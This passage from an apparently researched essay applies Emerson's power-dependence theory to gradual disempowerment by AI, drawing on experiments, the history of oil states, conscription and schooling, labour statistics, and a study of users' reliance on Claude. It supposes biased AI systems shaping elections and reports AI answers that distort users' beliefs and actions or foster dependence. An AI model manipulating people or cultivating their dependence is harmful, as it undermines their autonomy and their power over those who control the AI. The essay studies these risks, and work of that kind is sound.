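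All these remedies are easier to secure while people still have something to bargain with. Hadshar agreed with the 80,000 Hours interviewer that manual work might rise in value for a time, because robots may take longer to replace it than AI takes to replace office work. Manual workers would then have more leverage than they do today, and could use it to press for stronger institutions before that leverage disappeared.

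### Objections

People might keep their votes after losing their jobs. A politician who needs votes to stay in office depends on voters whether or not they work, and by Emerson's equations this gives voters power. But the politician needs votes only as long as somebody enforces election results. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a government that cancelled an election today would suffer serious harm, partly because people can strike or rebel. A government with an automated economy and army might lose very little by cancelling one.

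Hadshar finds it more plausible that the United States will keep holding elections than that it will abolish voting. In this scenario, biased AI systems help choose the candidates, who compete by offering larger state payments, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Voters would keep some leverage over the size of their payments but lose it over almost everything else.

The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, also pointed out that retired and unemployed people already vote and that governments broadly look after them. This is good evidence against any claim that a person's political power depends on their own work. Hadshar answered that most of the world's people live outside democracies, that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces more of what we read, and that nobody should have to rely on a ruler's good convictions.

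Emerson's theory suggests another answer, that pensioners belong to a larger group the state does need. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so they have reason to defend pensioners' rights. If AI did all the work, there would be no workers to defend them. The example of pensioners shows that institutions can protect some people the state doesn't need, but it doesn't show that those institutions would survive if the state needed nobody.

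Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out people's reactions. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so in their scenario society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe a technology will do, often before it has done it, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. The mere expectation of very advanced AI might therefore cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

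Emerson's theory supports part of this criticism. It predicts that the weaker party in an unbalanced relation will look for relief, which is good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth. But Jedlička's description of the scenario is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and they propose countermeasures. People's expectations can also speed up the loss of leverage, as when they stop training for jobs they think AI will take.

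People who share an interest in resisting also may not resist. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people who could oppose a concentration of power may be preoccupied with war or unemployment, or may be making too much money from their investments to object. Jedlička's objection also does not refute the central claim, because it questions whether people would let their leverage disappear, while Kulveit and colleagues' main concern is what would follow if it did. Resistance often requires leverage, so it is most likely to succeed while employers and armies still need people.

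## Evidence from experiments, history and present-day data

The argument that people lose leverage when nobody needs them assumes that power follows dependence. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly in the laboratory, where they can control who has alternatives and observe who gets better terms.

### Experiments on alternatives

Emerson ended his 1962 paper with six findings from two experiments. People conformed more to a group's demands when they cared more about what it offered, and less when other groups accepted them. In groups with high turnover, members with the highest and lowest status conformed most. Weak participants formed coalitions to control strong ones, and the less dependent member of a coalition received the largest rewards. These findings fit the theory, but Emerson printed no data, so readers can't tell how large the effects were or how many people took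 part.

The remaining finding looks like a contradiction. Acceptance by other groups generally made people conform less, yet highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too. Emerson attributed the valued members' conformity to status-giving. This explanation is plausible, but it lets the theory fit either more or less conformity from people with good alternatives. A proper test would measure separately how much status the group gave and how much its members wanted it.

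Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi (1983) published a fuller test in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks*. Five people held positions in a network whose profitable deals formed a line:

C1 – B1 – A – B2 – C2

Neighbours bargained over how to divide a fixed number of points, and each person could complete only one deal per round. B1 and B2 earned more than A, and their advantage grew as the rounds went on, even though A sat at the centre and so would have ranked first on most measures of network position.

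Every possible deal in the line includes B1 or B2, so a round can have at most two deals, and A, C1 and C2 compete for them. If A asks B1 for too much, B1 can deal with C1 instead, who has no other profitable partner. A also has two possible partners, but each of them can make a deal without A.

The result depends on the one-deal rule. If B1 and B2 needed goods that could reach them only through A, they would depend on A because of its central position. Similarly, even when many activities pass through a worker or profession at the centre of an economy, its safety depends on whether the people on either side could get what they need without it.

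Power also depends on how good the alternatives are. Molm's *The value of exchange* reports an experiment in which a person's power over a partner rose with the value of what that person could get from other partners. The availability of other partners had about as strong an effect. The result supports Emerson's decision to count the drawbacks of an alternative, and it suggests that a cheap but poor AI substitute would weaken workers less than a good one.

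People usually pay their taxes without negotiating each payment, and hope for decent services in return. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, expected people to use power less in exchanges like this, where nobody agrees the terms in advance, than in explicit bargaining. Their experiment supported the reasoning behind the theory but only some of its specific predictions. The inequalities found in bargaining experiments may therefore not be equally large between citizens and states.

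### Coercion in the laboratory

The sociologist Linda Molm spent ten years studying what happens when people can punish as well as reward each other. She began with five experiments comparing the two powers. The most surprising result was that people in all positions seldom used coercion, even those who were at a disadvantage in exchanging rewards and could have used punishment to get more.

Molm (1997), in *The structural determination of power use*, explains this by a difference between the power to reward and the power to punish. Someone with a better trading partner withholds rewards from the old one just by trading elsewhere, without intending to pressure anybody, whereas punishment has to be deliberate. When Molm changed the experiment so that a structural advantage led people to use either kind of power, the two had equal effects on who got what.

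This difference matters for automation because an employer who turns to AI can withdraw work from people without intending to harm them, as the hospital did with its radiologists. People who have lost their jobs can use any power they still have to disrupt only if they decide to do so, organise themselves and accept the risk of retaliation.

*Dependence and risk* (1997), also by Molm, attributes the low use of punishment to fear of loss, since people who need a partner's rewards don't want to provoke that partner into giving even less. *The effects of coercion* (1997) adds that norms of fairness also restrain punishment, and that coercion worked better when people could use it without risking retaliation. In an experiment with computer-simulated partners, frequent punishment for withholding rewards made people give more without making them retaliate more. Strong and consistent punishment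 also caused the least resentment. The threat of disruption may therefore give people real leverage that they are reluctant to use.

Most exchange experiments don't let anyone simply take what another person has. Emanuelson and Willer's *External Threat as Coercion* helps show why this matters by comparing two arrangements. In both, one coercer faces five victims, who each start a round with 10 points. The coercer can punish two of them and loses 1 point each time. Punishment only destroys the victim's points in one arrangement, while in the other the coercer takes them.

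Emanuelson and Willer predict the payment by assuming that both sides resist a proposed deal equally. A side's resistance is the amount by which the deal falls short of its best outcome, divided by the amount by which the deal beats having no agreement. If punishment only destroys points, a payment of p gives

(9 − p)/(p + 1) = p/(10 − p)

The left side is the coercer's resistance and the right side is the victim's. The solution is p = 4.5. In earlier experiments by Willer, coercers obtained an average of 5.39 points from each victim they did not punish.

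Coercers who could confiscate obtained 8.41. Confiscation left them a profit of 9 after the cost of the punishment, so they had no reason to accept less. They also punished the victims who offered least, which led victims to outbid one another. In Emerson's terms, coercers who could confiscate had an alternative to the victims' agreement, while those who could only destroy still needed victims to hand something over.

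The victims would have done better by acting together. If all five had refused to pay, the coercer could have taken everything from only two of them, for a total loss of 20 points, whereas they would have lost 45 by paying 9 points each. The game's rules made competition natural, but the difference in losses shows how much a coalition can be worth even against someone able to take by force.

Emanuelson and Willer also tested protection against an outside raider, which resembles a government taxing people for defence. Protectors who could bargain freely received an average of 4.02 points, less than the predicted 5.3. When a simulated protector protected everyone only if all five victims offered the maximum, payments averaged 8.45 points.

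These experiments can show that changing people's alternatives changes the terms they accept, because the experimenters choose the alternatives. But the stakes are small and the rules are fixed. Participants can't spend years finding new partners, pass a law or replace the experimenter. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the effects of dependence than of how people might change it.

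### Oil and democracy

States funded by oil are the usual historical comparison for states that might be funded by AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) applies the comparison to governments funded by taxes on AI but does not test it. The comparison needs some qualification because several rich Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous services and public jobs. Those citizens may live comfortably and still have little say in government.

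In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested the political claim with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a 0–10 scale of democracy because of its oil. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil could tax less and spend more on patronage, they could pay for stronger security forces, and oil wealth did not bring the social changes that often accompany democracy.

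Only the first explanation is mainly about governments needing taxpayers less. Stronger security forces help a government coerce people, which could reduce democracy even if the government still needed their taxes.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding that relying on natural resources makes countries more authoritarian. They argued that comparing oil states with other states could mislead, because the countries might have differed before anyone found oil. A country with weak institutions, for example, might fail both to develop other industries and to become democratic. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many estimates pointed the other way.

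Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change*. Using the same data, they found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments later took control of the industry and received far more of the money.

This reply fits Emerson's theory well, because oil reduces a government's need for taxpayers only if the government gets the revenue. But much else changed in the 1970s, and a break in the data can't by itself identify the cause. The evidence supports the claim that oil revenue has helped some autocracies avoid democracy, which is narrower than the conclusion people often draw from the rentier comparison. It doesn't show that new revenue would make an established democracy collapse. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil,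 and has remained one.

Who receives the income also matters for AI. A country might host very productive AI companies and still depend on workers' taxes if the companies paid little tax.

Oil states also can't show what happens when a government hardly needs people, because they still need soldiers, officials and oil workers, even if some of the workers come from abroad. If dependence matters, a state with automated offices and security forces could behave worse than any oil state has, though we can't directly estimate how much worse from the history of oil.

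### Machines, armies and schools

Irwin and colleagues describe a period of automation in early industrial Britain, from about 1790 to 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, who lacked the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Other changes, such as population growth, may also have held wages down. Workers eventually found factory jobs, so employers still needed people. The disempowerment argument concerns a case in which no new need for workers appears.

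Mass armies made states more dependent on their people. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012) studied top rates of inheritance tax in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. They found strong evidence that mobilising a large part of the population for war led to higher taxes on the rich, and little evidence that giving all men the vote did so.

This is some of the best historical support for the argument, because it separates the effect of being needed from the effect of having a vote. It also weakens the reply that people could keep their leverage through elections after losing their jobs. However, Scheve and Stasavage's explanation is partly about fairness. Many people thought that a state that conscripted young men should also "conscript" wealth, especially when some of the rich were profiting from the war. Conscripts also had little freedom to refuse, so the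 need for soldiers gave governments a reason to use force as well as to make concessions.

The history of schooling gives less support to the disempowerment argument, which says that governments that depend on people's work have a reason to educate them. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Agustina Paglayan used data covering 109 countries and 200 years. She found that state-controlled primary schooling typically appeared about a century before democracy, and that democratisation had little or no average effect on enrolment. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to primary school.

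These findings fit the idea that rulers had their own reasons to provide schools, but a shortage of productive workers need not have been one of them. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argues that governments expanded schooling after civil wars and other mass violence to teach obedience. In this account, rulers depended on people mainly to refrain from rebelling.

Paglayan's work therefore supports the general claim that states educate people when it serves the state, but casts doubt on its economic version. It also suggests that schools could survive automation as long as rulers feared unrest. If AI surveillance made revolt impossible, that reason for schooling might disappear too. In either case, public schools would be poor evidence that the public had power over the government.

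### Work and wages today

If AI were already reducing workers' leverage, we might expect labour to receive a smaller share of income. In official US statistics, labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, long before employers could use modern AI, so we can't tell from this figure how much AI has contributed.

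Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records to study workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among those aged 22 to 25 fell by about 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment among experienced workers held up. The change appeared more in hiring than in pay.

Emerson's theory can explain this pattern. A new graduate who mostly does what an AI can do is easier to replace than someone who knows the firm's customers. But the study measures employment rather than the outcome of bargaining. Workers who keep their jobs might find it harder to get a raise, or they might gain leverage because only they can supervise the AI.

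Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on AI, including a rule that studios can't require writers to use it. Studios still needed writers, so the writers had the leverage to restrict a possible substitute. One successful strike doesn't show how AI has affected bargaining in general, and the AI systems available to studios in 2023 were much weaker than those employers have now.

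### People's dependence on AI

Employment data concern how much employers need people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) bears on how much people depend on AI. It studied how people use AI in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

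Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered if they come to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own or act against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript whether this has happened, so the study mostly measures the potential for it. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

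The study also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including reliance on the AI. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for severe cases:

| What the ratings measured | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
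| Emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations. In 0.018%, users appeared to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and then regretting it.

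Of these measures, reliance comes closest to Emerson's concept of dependence. The severe category covers people who say they can't get through the day without the AI. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Emerson would say that these users depended heavily on the AI because they had few alternatives. In most of the remaining conversations, users still had some human support but felt that it left gaps.

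Holding a distorted belief is different from depending on AI. Someone can believe a false claim from an AI they would hardly miss, or depend on an AI that gives them excellent advice. The headline rates therefore don't measure the share of people who depend on AI. The study also looked at conversations one at a time, so it could miss someone who asks for help in a hundred short chats.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, which might be a change in who gave feedback. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This resembles the assumption in Oberman's model that users who rely on an AI approve of it more, although the study compared conversations rather than following users as their reliance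 grew.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether selecting for approval encourages disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such answers, then selected among them using a model of human preferences, of the kind developers use in training. Stronger selection did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. Approval may therefore do little to prevent reliance, but may not always encourage it.

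Growing reliance on AI would give the AI, or the company controlling it, more power over users. But even a rapid rise in reliance would not show that employers or governments needed people less. People could lose leverage for both reasons at once, since a worker might depend on an AI for advice while an employer used it to do the worker's job.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

In the experiments and much of the history, a party loses power when others gain a usable alternative to it. B1 could replace A in the laboratory, and oil became a political problem mainly once governments could spend oil revenue instead of taxes. The fall in junior hiring is consistent with this process, but it is too recent and narrow to show a wider loss of power.

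The experimental and historical evidence conflict on the use of force. Molm's participants rarely punished anyone, whereas states have conscripted millions of people and built schools to make them obey. Governments have police and armies, and they often have less reason to fear retaliation than a student facing an equal in a laboratory. Molm also found that coercion becomes more effective when those using it don't fear retaliation, so her results give little reason to expect restraint from a government whose citizens can no longer retaliate.
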